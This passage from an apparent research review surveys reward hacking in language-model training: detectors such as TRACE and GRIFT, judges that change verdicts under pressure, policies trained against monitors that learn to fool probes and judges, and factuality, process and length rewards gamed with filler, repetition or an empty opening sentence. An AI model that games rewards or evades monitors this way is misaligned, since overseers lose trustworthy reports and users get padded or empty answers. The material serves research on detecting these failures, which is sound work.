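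The negative-number loophole shows why reading the reasoning can fail to reveal a shortcut. The model often solved the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so almost nothing in its working looked wrong. When the researchers forced it to answer early, its answers were already negative. The working sometimes contained a clue. In a chessboard puzzle numbered 0, the model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, said it needed to check this, and then answered 0.

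Monitors did better when the shortcut took some work to use. If the hint was an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to write out the calculation, and the larger monitor could detect it. So the two methods are useful for different shortcuts.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also used TRACE scores to look for an unknown loophole. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model correctly identified the problem numbers as the source of the answers. However, they had told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the question, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would find a loophole that nobody suspected.

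### Padding, easy tasks and missing reasoning

Padding the reasoning shouldn't hide a shortcut. If the second model in the example doubles the length of its reasoning, it can still answer from the hint at every cut, so its score stays near 0.89. In the experiments, chain-of-thought length changed in much the same way in hacking and non-hacking models, so length alone would not have revealed the hacking.

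But extra text after the solution can make a genuine solution look like a shortcut. Suppose the first model solves the problem and then writes the same amount again to check its answer. Its reward now reaches 0.9 halfway through and stays there, which raises its score from 0.33 to 0.61. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest correcting for this by comparing the trained and untrained models on questions known to have no loophole, but they did not test the correction.

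Easy tasks cause the same problem without any padding. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced early answers from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the forced answers were already highly accurate at the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually. The early answers on MMLU-Redux were accurate because the models already knew them, not because the models were cheating, so the written reasoning was unnecessary.

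Larger models could usually settle on an answer earlier than smaller ones. Improving without shortcuts could therefore raise a policy's TRACE score, because problems that used to need reasoning become easy. In the original experiments, the scores of models trained without loopholes instead stayed flat or fell, but those were small models working on problems chosen to be hard. Multiple-choice questions add another difficulty, since a model can guess.

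Cutting the reasoning short can also give reassuring results. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) used partial reasoning to check whether its trained models relied on what they wrote. In nearly all of them, the final answer became more probable as the model kept more of its reasoning, as expected if the answer depends at least partly on that reasoning.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the original TRACE paper, found weaker results for TRACE. Its F1 was about 60% on code and on multiple-choice logic problems. In mathematics, it was at most 53% early in training, when a warning would be most useful. The paper's own method, GRIFT, reached about 80% on code and logic. For each response, GRIFT calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more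 likely. It uses these changes to sort the responses into two groups, and a language model inspects 16 examples from each to decide which group contains the hacks.

They also used both methods to remove hacked responses from training data. The table shows the model's accuracy when it couldn't use the loophole.

| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| With the loophole throughout | 5.7% | 16.2% |
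| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Then fine-tuned on random rewarded responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then fine-tuned on responses chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on responses chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Without any loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |

TRACE helped a little in mathematics, but on code it was no better than choosing at random. Neither method came close to removing the loophole, so finding and fixing it is still the better remedy.

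Both methods also need some reasoning to examine. In one of the original code experiments, the smallest model stopped writing any reasoning, so neither TRACE nor the monitor could assess it. Many minimal-effort strategies also leave no reasoning to examine. If a policy writes "Thought process:" and stops, TRACE has nothing to cut, although a simple length check would catch it.

Finally, the tester must be able to recompute the reward. Cutting one response at five points and generating five answers from each requires 25 evaluations, which is practical for a program or a reward model but not for human raters. For a coding agent, the tester would also have to restore the files to their state at each cut. Diligence tests that examine the agent's finished work or its report are much simpler.

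### Could TRACE catch a hedge or a refusal?

The original experiments covered only mathematics and code, but the arithmetic suggests what might happen elsewhere. If an evaluator accepts a stock hedge 60% of the time and the model is ready to write it from the start, the reward is 0.6 at every cut, so the score is also 0.6. That is much higher than the 0.33 for the model that worked through its problem, so TRACE might flag the hedge.

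This method might also flag an honest "I don't know." A model often doesn't need a long chain of thought to respond appropriately when it has no information about a person or when a request is dangerous. A high score shows that the model could have given an acceptable response early, but not whether it should have given a different one.

To help detect hedging, the tester could require a definite answer at each cut and check whether it is right, rather than whether the evaluator accepts it. If these answers are right 80% of the time from halfway through the reasoning, but the model still concludes that the outcome is impossible to predict, it has withheld an answer it could probably have given. If the forced answers never do better than chance, the hedge was honest. This test requires a reference answer, which most medical and legal advice lacks. It also doesn't help with refusals, because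 a model's ability to answer a request doesn't settle whether it should.

### Detectors that read only the output

People who use a commercial model usually can't cut its reasoning short and make it continue, so they depend on detectors that read its output. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested such detectors on 517 records of coding work. Its benchmark is, confusingly, also called TRACE. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when it read each record alone and 63% when it could compare several.

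*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) trained a small model to detect reward hacking from records of agents' work. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on honest records, it caught 83% of hacks, compared with 71% for a judge model given the same information, and it cost roughly one ten-thousandth as much. However, its training and test records came from the same collection, so it may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of hack.

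Political interviews are a useful source of examples for research on evasive answers. The competition *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked teams to classify US presidents' interview answers as clear replies, clear non-replies or ambivalent. Clear replies give the requested information, while clear non-replies openly decline, claim ignorance or ask for clarification. Ambivalent answers are everything in between, including those that are vague, partial or about something else.

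Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, trained a small language model to classify answers as clear replies, ambivalent replies or open non-replies. Their system placed eighth among 40 teams, with an F1 of 0.76 averaged over the three categories, compared with 0.89 for the best team. It misclassified 55 of the 237 answers in the final test, and 36 of those errors were between clear and ambivalent replies. It labelled 12 of the 35 open non-replies as ambivalent and none as clear replies.

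Many of the ambivalent answers that the classifier labelled clear had a confident tone. Asked whether there was a specific target for reducing violence, one president replied, "Enough for the Government to succeed." The classifier labelled this clear, although it contains no target. It also labelled some short, direct answers ambivalent. For example, when an interviewer asked about a "billion dollar steal", the president replied that the real figure was a hundred billion dollars. Syed and Pedersen inferred these patterns from reading individual errors and did not test them, for example by removing the confident phrase and classifying the answer again.

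Grok-4-Fast, a much larger model, had similar trouble. In *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Tran Tan and Dinh Thien (2026) asked it to reason about each answer and choose among nine finer categories. It recognised 75% of the answers that openly declined and 88% of those that claimed ignorance, but only 19% of those that dodged the question. It also labelled 42% of implicit answers as explicit. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suggest that the model often treated staying on topic as evidence that an answer was direct.

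People find these distinctions difficult too. Syed and Pedersen report that human annotators agreed on the three broad categories with a kappa of only 0.65. A president's answer also differs from a chatbot's, since a politician may avoid a question for reasons that a language model doesn't have. But the errors show a risk in using such a classifier as a reward. A policy could earn credit for dropping tentative words without adding information, and lose it for answering briefly.

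### How firmly judges grade hedging and refusal

A judge model that grades evasiveness should also keep its verdict when questioned. *Jagged Judges*, published by Meta in August 2026, tested this with nine leading models on several kinds of judgement. In the hedging and refusal tasks, the judges rated responses to political prompts, such as requests to support a position. The researchers then argued with the judges for up to ten turns.

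The table gives the average share of yes-or-no verdicts that changed. The last column, for comparison, is for judging whether a response was harmful.

| Pressure on the judge | Hedging | Refusal | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 12% | 27% | 28% |
| A counterargument | 30% | 36% | 18% |
| A claim of expert authority | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| An invented consensus of reviewers | 54% | 69% | 29% |
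| At least one of three models adapting its arguments | 64% | 68% | 70% |

Judges were much more stable when nobody argued with them. Averaged over all tasks, repeating the question or making trivial changes altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Judges differed far more under pressure. On hedging, GPT-5.2 kept 89% of its verdicts on average across the types of pressure, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet kept 13%.

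These rates are probably higher than for ordinary responses, because the researchers chose borderline cases. In a follow-up on harmfulness that used ordinary cases, every type of pressure except the adaptive one changed fewer verdicts. The hedging and refusal tasks also have no agreed right answers, so some changes may have been improvements. In the tasks with right answers, 56% to 63% of changes under the scripted types of pressure were for the worse.

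A judge that scores responses during training normally gives one verdict, and nobody argues with it afterwards, so its consistency under repetition matters more than its resistance to argument. But a response can contain an argument for its own quality, and training can teach a policy to include one. Asking several judges is an easy way to find doubtful cases, because the more evenly the nine models split at first, the more likely their verdicts were to change later.

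### Training against a monitor

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda studied what happens when a detector becomes part of the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B without a chain of thought, so every monitor had to rely on the answer or the model's internal activity. In their main task, the model could pass a coding problem by replacing the function that ran the tests. In another task, it could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Such agreement is closer to a minimal-effort strategy.

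The coding experiment used two kinds of monitor, a judge model (Qwen3 235B) and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. The policy lost points whenever either monitor flagged it. In most runs, the policy still learned to hack.

Accuracy before training did not predict which monitors would work. The researchers made artificial monitors whose mistakes were completely random, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally accurate or better. With random mistakes, which Gupta and Joshi's survey also found less harmful, the policy's best choice depends only on the average reward. A successful hack earned 3.5 points and lost 3 if the monitor caught it. With 90% accuracy, its average reward was

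3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt earned 0.5 points for code that ran and another 3 if it passed the tests, which happened about 35% of the time. The monitor's false alarms took away 0.3 points on average, leaving about 1.25, which was still more than hacking earned. On the same assumptions, hacking would earn more if the monitor's accuracy fell below about 82%.

Training against a real monitor, whose mistakes aren't random, reduced the monitor's accuracy by 43% in three runs. A block of explanation followed the code in 29% of hacks, up from 5% in unmonitored runs, and printed test results with neat labels rose from 5% to 21%. But each of these features was only very weakly correlated with the monitor's mistakes, so they explain little of the decline by themselves.

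When training penalized responses flagged by a probe, the policy first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activity also shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. Dropping the flagged responses from training instead prevented this shift, but the policy still learned the hacks the probe had missed from the start. Dropping responses gave no benefit with judge models.

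Larger penalties suppressed more hacking, but they also trained the policy more strongly to satisfy the monitor. With the largest penalty, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers that the probe scored favourably. Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs on hard problems hacked, compared with 60% on easy ones, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits became established on hard problems.

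Wong and colleagues recommend stronger judges, more sensitive alarms and easier training problems. Judges that looked equally good before training led to different results. The policy trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B. In the medical task, the recommended changes reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance.

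Nobody in these studies trained a policy against its TRACE score. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that doing so would teach the policy to use the shortcut only after writing its full reasoning, so that forced early answers fail. Developers could avoid that pressure by using TRACE only to audit finished models. They could also keep a judge model out of training and use it as an independent check, but hacks that fool one judge can also fool others. When Wong and colleagues showed the hacks that had fooled their judge to three judges that had played no part in training, the accuracy of those three fell by 30% to 34%.

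## Factual answers that say less, and a reward for detail

An evaluator can check a long factual answer one statement at a time, which catches errors that a judge of the whole answer might miss. But this method doesn't detect omitted facts, so a model can score well by saying very little. In 2025, researchers at Meta tried to prevent this with a reward function that also rewarded detail. However, they trained their main model with the weight on detail set to zero.

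### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most work on this problem uses a checker that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe in *VERISCORE*. A language model lists the answer's verifiable claims, each about a single event or state, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." It skips advice, opinions and fiction. A program then searches Google for each claim and passes at most ten results to a model, which labels the claim supported or unsupported. The share of supported claims is the answer's *precision*.

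An unsupported claim may still be true. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted less than 3% and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore counts the inconclusive ones as unsupported, so a true but obscure detail can lower an answer's score, which a well-known fact rarely does.

The bigger problem is that precision doesn't measure how much information an answer contains. An answer with three claims, all true, has a precision of 1.0, while one with 20 claims, 18 of them true, has a precision of only 0.9 despite containing six times as many true claims. Pham and colleagues note that rewards based on precision alone favour short, less detailed answers.

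F1@K corrects for this by adding a target for the number of true claims. Song and colleagues took it from SAFE, a checker that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024. If an answer makes *T* claims and *S* of them are supported, then

P = S/T, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

*R* stands for recall, and *K* is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. With *K* = 20, the three-claim answer has a recall of 0.15 and an F1@K of 0.26, while the longer answer scores 0.9 on both.

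In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five training methods on biographies. The model with the highest precision, 37%, typically wrote three words, which it had learned to do from short question-and-answer data. Its F1@K was 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model, whose precision was 35%.

F1@K also has weaknesses. Researchers usually set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies at 0.44 with *K* = 5 and 0.33 with *K* = 29. Recall also counts true claims that the question didn't call for. Padding an answer with true claims raises its score even beyond *K* supported claims, because it raises precision. If 20 of an answer's 25 claims are supported, adding 20 obvious facts raises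 its F1@20 from 0.89 to 0.94.

### Meta's three-part reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026), first released in August 2025, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the reward

S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × preference.

The first part is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each additional claim add less than the one before. The third is meant to keep answers relevant. The original model compares the new answer with one of its own, and *preference* is 1 if it rates the new answer higher and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

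The added 1 prevents an error and also changes how the answers rank. Under S/(T + 1), the three-claim answer scores 0.75 and the longer one 0.86, which already reverses their order. Amatya and colleagues point out that this part of the reward rises with the number of claims whenever precision stays the same. A policy therefore has some reason to give detail even when λ is zero.

The reward also determines how probable another claim should be before a policy adds it. The table starts from the answer with 18 supported claims out of 20.

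| Reward | A further claim pays if its chance of being supported exceeds |
|---|---|
| Plain precision, S/T | 90% |
| S/(T + 1) | 86% |
| With the detail term, λ = 0.01 | 85% |
| With the detail term, λ = 0.1 | 77% |

Rewarding detail makes the policy take more risks, as intended. But none of these thresholds depends on whether the claim answers the question. If someone asks about a little-known lawyer, all four rewards favor adding a textbook fact about the law but leaving out a detail of the lawyer's career that has a 70% chance of being supported.

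Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then added many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

### What each part changed

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions written by a larger model. They first fine-tuned it on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 questions, then used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow to use as a reward, so they ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds.

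They tested the resulting models on six sets of fact-seeking prompts, including biographies and questions that even leading models answered with about 40% precision. The table gives averages over the six sets. The last column shows how GPT-4o rated each model's answers against the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
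|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The third row has the best scores on the factual measures and the worst on preference. The researchers examined these answers and found that the model had added correct, general statements that had little to do with the question. Such statements are nearly always true, so adding them raised both precision and detail.

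Adding the relevance part to precision brought preference back above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose this version as their main model. The share of unsupported claims, which they call the hallucination rate, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and the number of supported claims rose by 23%.

Since the main model had λ = 0, its extra detail did not come from the detail term. The S/(T + 1) term may explain part of it, although it gives little incentive to add claims once an answer has dozens. Going from 20 supported claims out of 20 to 30 out of 30 raises this term by only 0.015.

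With λ = 0.1, the model wrote about 15 more supported claims per answer than the main model, but also six more unsupported ones, and GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers. With the smaller weight, which worked better, the model added about four supported claims and two unsupported ones, and GPT-4o still preferred its answers slightly more than half the time. The researchers consider the smaller weight reasonable for users who want more detail and don't mind some related information.

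The relevance check is coarse because it applies to the whole answer, not to each claim. Results on the hardest questions suggest that some filler may have passed it. On those questions, the main model's supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer and its precision rose from 22% to 55%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 47% of the time. The training questions had no reference answers from which the model could learn new facts, so the added claims were probably not all specific facts the user wanted. The study had no human evaluation, partly because checking a single long answer by hand costs an estimated $4.

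### Trivial and repeated claims

The detail term counts the supported claims that the checker extracts. A policy can increase that count without adding information, for example by repeating itself. If it restates each of the 18 supported claims in the longer example, and the checker counts every restatement, the first two parts of the reward rise from 1.15 to 1.28 with λ = 0.1. That gain of 0.13 is larger than the maximum relevance reward of 0.1. VeriScore sometimes counts repeats. Amatya and colleagues found that it credited one biography twice for saying that its subject was a community leader.

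Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* how far such tricks can raise a precision score. They trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2 to write biographies full of obvious or repeated statements, then scored the results with FActScore, an older checker designed for biographies, and with CORE, the fix they proposed.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
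| Mistral-7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model, easily beat Mistral's ordinary biographies by stating the obvious. CORE starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists". It weights each claim in the answer by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only those statements. It then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another, and only these count towards the score.

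Jiang and colleagues designed CORE to measure precision, but a developer could also use it to count claims for a detail reward, where it would remove repeats and most trivial facts. Facts about immigration law are neither repeated nor obvious, so catching them would take CORE's optional relevance check. CORE also lowers some honest scores. On medical questions, the score for ordinary answers fell from 83% to 71%.

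Similar tricks have appeared in training on other tasks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that matched those written by people. When the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. After the researchers switched to an F1 score and trained for longer, it began repeating the same ones. They then told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

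### Did later work confirm the result?

Amatya and colleagues made the closest attempt to reproduce Meta's result, but their run was too small to settle the question. They used the same starting model with about a tenth of the training, and they updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, while the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. The reward also hardly changed during training, so the run shows little about what the full method would do.

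In their first run, which left the relevance part out of the reward, the model was asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez. It said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward. If the model had stopped after admitting that it didn't know, it would have scored 0, because an answer without claims has *S* = 0. The reward thus encouraged the model to pad an admission that it didn't know. Even with the relevance part restored, the average reward for biographies rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

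About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims, but the original model wrote them too. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the original model's precision on biographies from 35% to 28%, and the trained model's from 34% to 30%. The short run therefore shows that the reward gave credit for filler, but not that training increased it.

Rewards based on VeriScore have had mixed results on other models. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used one as a baseline. Average F1@K on five test sets rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell by about half a point for the two smaller Qwen3 models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) found that a VeriScore reward reduced Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate in long answers from 62% to 41%, but also lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general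 helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. The model had learned to give irrelevant facts and vague, trivially true statements, much like Meta's model trained without the relevance part of the reward.

Chen, Asai and colleagues proposed a simpler reward of 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, so adding filler doesn't increase it. The hallucination rate fell to 37.5%, and the AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9. On biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so the model mostly removed errors.

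However, this reward strongly favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a three-claim answer has no errors 86% of the time, and a 20-claim answer only 36% of the time. The method relies on the KL penalty to keep answers close to their original length. With a weaker penalty, the policy wrote very short answers that said little.

Luo and colleagues fine-tune a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to write its answer from the reliable steps, without rewarding either brevity or detail. Average F1@K rose to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 69.1 for Qwen3-8B, higher than with the VeriScore reward. After a further round of training, Qwen3-8B reached 70.6 with answers 63% shorter than before. Evidently, much of the earlier text added no supported claims that raised the score.

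### Paying for the facts the question needs

A reward for detail could instead count specific facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined a reward for truthfulness with one for covering a checklist of facts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared this kind of reward with a general reward for detail. For each question, two language models listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third merged their lists. Required points were worth 80% of the coverage score, and optional points counted only after the answer had covered every required one.

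The table shows each model's percentage of answers with no unsupported sentence, its coverage score out of 100, and its number of factual sentences per answer.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21 / 46 / 16 | 21 / 36 / 19 |
| Support only | 41 / 33 / 12 | 51 / 16 / 9 |
| Support, detail and preference | 31 / 42 / 20 | 50 / 22 / 9 |
| Key points only | 10 / 55 / 36 | 15 / 53 / 35 |
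| Support, key points and preference | 27 / 50 / 25 | 38 / 46 / 18 |

When support was the only reward, both models said less and left out more of what the question required. Adding Meta's detail and preference terms to the reward restored the length of Qwen's answers but not their full coverage, and hardly helped the DeepSeek model.

This was a harsher test than Meta's, because the support reward was all or nothing. A single unsupported sentence removed a full point, whereas Meta's reward deducts much less for one error in a long answer. At λ = 0.1, going from nine supported sentences to 19 added only 0.07 points, so the ten extra sentences raised the expected reward only if they lowered the chance of a completely supported answer by less than seven percentage points.

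Rewarding only key points produced the opposite failure: long answers that covered more but were rarely free of unsupported sentences. The medical rubrics likewise gave credit for coverage without deducting for poor additions. The combined reward in the last row improved both support and coverage over the original models, but it gave up much of the gain in support. The key points also still had to be right, since a fact missing from the list earned nothing for coverage.

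Another approach is to penalize filler. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts points for text that a judge finds irrelevant or thin. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) redefines precision as the share of an answer's content that is both correct and necessary, and combines it with how much of a rubric the answer covers. Under this definition, a true fact about garden design would lower a biography's score instead of raising it.

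This requires a judge that can tell which facts are necessary, and current judges may be too strict. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two of the researchers reviewed a model's relevance labels. Among the claims on which the two agreed, they confirmed 99% of the model's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. A reward based on those labels would often penalize details that belonged in the answer, and the policy could avoid the penalty by leaving them out.

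## Rewards for length and visible reasoning

A reward for factual detail counts claims that a checker has looked up, but other effort-sensitive rewards depend on unverified signs of work, such as a long answer or careful-looking steps. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained the same small model against two process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Training against one led the small model to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem, while training against the other led it to write elaborate solutions that were nearly always wrong.

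### Two process reward models that failed in opposite ways

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The process reward model supplied the whole reward. The researchers also tracked how often the final answers were right, but did not use this in training.

Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the solution's chance of success after each step, and its last estimate served as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores steps to identify the first wrong one, so the reward was the lowest score of any step.

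| | Skywork reward model | Qwen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Right answers | Never above 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy wrote | Elaborate, flawed solutions | One empty sentence |

The Qwen model gave the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." a reward of 1.0, the highest possible. The model was arguably right to find no error, since the sentence contains no mathematics. If the reward is the lowest step score, adding a step can lower the reward but can't raise it unless the new step changes how the model scores the others. A solution with nine steps that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.3 earns 0.3. Judge models have also accepted very similar openings, but they wrongly reported that these matched the reference answer.

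An earlier test had made the Qwen reward model look like the safer of the two. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings they found raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and typically contained connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks. The same search lowered the Qwen model's score from 0.66 to 0.44. But the search could only add text to a solution, so it could not test what would happen when the policy left the solution out.

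### How much of the reward was style?

To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, the researchers had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not seen in training. They then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

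Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Rewording alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score from a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average.

Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component, but it is not evidence of better mathematics, since the policy still got almost nothing right. Rewording keeps the order of the steps and the general shape of the argument, which the policy may also have learned to make look convincing. The 43% is therefore better read as the share due to wording than as the total share due to appearances.

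Before training, style seemed to have almost no effect on either reward model's scores. Rewording, padding or trimming a solution changed the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Those tests used ordinary edits, whereas reinforcement learning tries thousands of variations and reinforces the ones that score highest. A bias that is negligible on average can still be large for the few phrasings that the policy settles on.

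The researchers attribute both failures to the models scoring local features, such as fluency and the correctness of single steps, rather than progress toward an answer. The Qwen model's average score fell by only 0.07 when they deleted the question, so it could evidently score most steps without the question. The explanation is less obvious for the Skywork model, which is supposed to estimate progress, but its estimate apparently relied heavily on what successful solutions usually look like.

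They suggest combining reward models that have different weaknesses, or also checking the final answer, but did not test either. A combination should at least stop the one-sentence reply, because announcing a solution doesn't make success more likely. The experiment was also severe, because a model this small almost never reaches a right answer on AIME problems, even when it makes an honest attempt. A model that often succeeded might have done better with the same reward models.

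### Length bias in preference training

Developers have known for years that ordinary reward models favour long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the increase in reward during training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and artificially generated dialogues (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group.

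They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length,

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. The last two columns show how often simulated human judges preferred the trained model to the starting model.

| Data | Tokens per answer, before and after | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Wins, learned reward | Wins, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
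| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer responses. A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned reward in every setting, although it did not measure quality.

The judges were language models that may prefer long answers, but such a preference can't fully explain the results of length-only training. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and picked the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference, because repetitive padding would have moved the policy too far from the starting model, so it had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.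 If they are right, rewarding length led the model to do a little real work.

Training with recent reward models can still make answers much longer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with a leading open reward model, and its average answer on a set of difficult chat prompts doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Its score on those prompts also rose, from 77.2 to 90.6. On AlpacaEval, a 4-billion-parameter version's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, but its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

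Other reward models now err in the opposite direction, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each problem they had a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. An older model was no better than chance on the unpadded solutions but usually chose the correct one once it was padded, so it was responding to length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse when the correct solution was padded.

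All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that phrase to right answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The labelers who trained InstructGPT may have rewarded hedging, but these reward models would discourage it, even when the doubt is justified.

### Scoring answers as if they were equally long

One remedy is to estimate the effect of length and remove it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a popular benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. They fitted the judge's choices to

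P(model wins) = σ(quality gap + φ × tanh(length gap / s) + difficulty),

where s is the typical size of the length gap, φ is how strongly length sways the judge, and the last term allows for some instructions being harder for one model than for the other. Because tanh flattens out, each additional stretch of text counts for less. Setting the length gap to zero then gives the win rate the model would be expected to have with answers as long as the baseline's.

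Before this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Afterwards, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

A developer could exploit this correction by cutting off the model's answers to only the instructions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove those losses from the score. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by slightly penalizing large values of φ, so that the formula attributes poor results to quality first.

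It also treats all length alike. If an answer wins because it covers a case that the baseline left out, some of the credit may be attributed to the answer's extra length and removed.

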